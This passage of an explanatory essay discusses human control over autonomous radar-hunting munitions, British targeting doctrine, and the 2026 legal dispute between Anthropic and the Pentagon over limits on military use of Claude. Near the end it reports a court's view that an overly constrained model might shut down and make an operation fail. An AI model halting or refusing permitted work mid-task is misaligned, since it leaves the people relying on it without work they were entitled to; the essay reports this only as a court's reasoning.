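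In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A similar commitment on SEAD would be much harder to make, because both countries could gain from a munition that attacks a radar before an operator can respond, while neither gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

### Britain's targeting plans

Britain's standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", is close to the American one because it lets the amount of involvement vary. British governments have also said that they do not have fully autonomous weapons and do not intend to develop them, but the value of that assurance depends on how "autonomous" is defined. British military doctrine published in 2017 described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No radar-hunting munition can do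 that, although several can be autonomous under the American definition.

In its 2025 defence review, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027. It would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that any suitable weapon could quickly attack a target found by any sensor. This network could make human approval more practical in SEAD. An aircraft or satellite might locate a radar, software could compare the radar's position with a current map of friendly units, and an officer could then choose the weapon.

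A connected system could weaken human approval if commanders used the time it saved only to attack more targets. The approving officer might see a target identified with high confidence without knowing which sensor had identified it or how old the information was. The system can spread a wrong identification as quickly as a correct one, so "context-appropriate" involvement would need to include an independent check and enough time to carry it out.

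### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the background from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused two days later. In early March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

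Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Test results could in principle change that assessment, but a moral objection to machines deciding whom to kill would remain however accurate they became. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording leaves the limits to the law, which does not generally require a person to approve each strike.

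Radar-hunting munitions do not need a language model to match radar pulses against a library, so the dispute is more relevant to software that helps staff choose targets and plan attacks, and to future weapons that might combine such software with a seeker.

The courts have disagreed about Anthropic's case. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. That would be a serious risk during a SEAD mission, when aircraft may depend on the software to track enemy radars. But the judges had to decide only whether the Pentagon had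 acted reasonably, not whether AI is reliable enough to select targets.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
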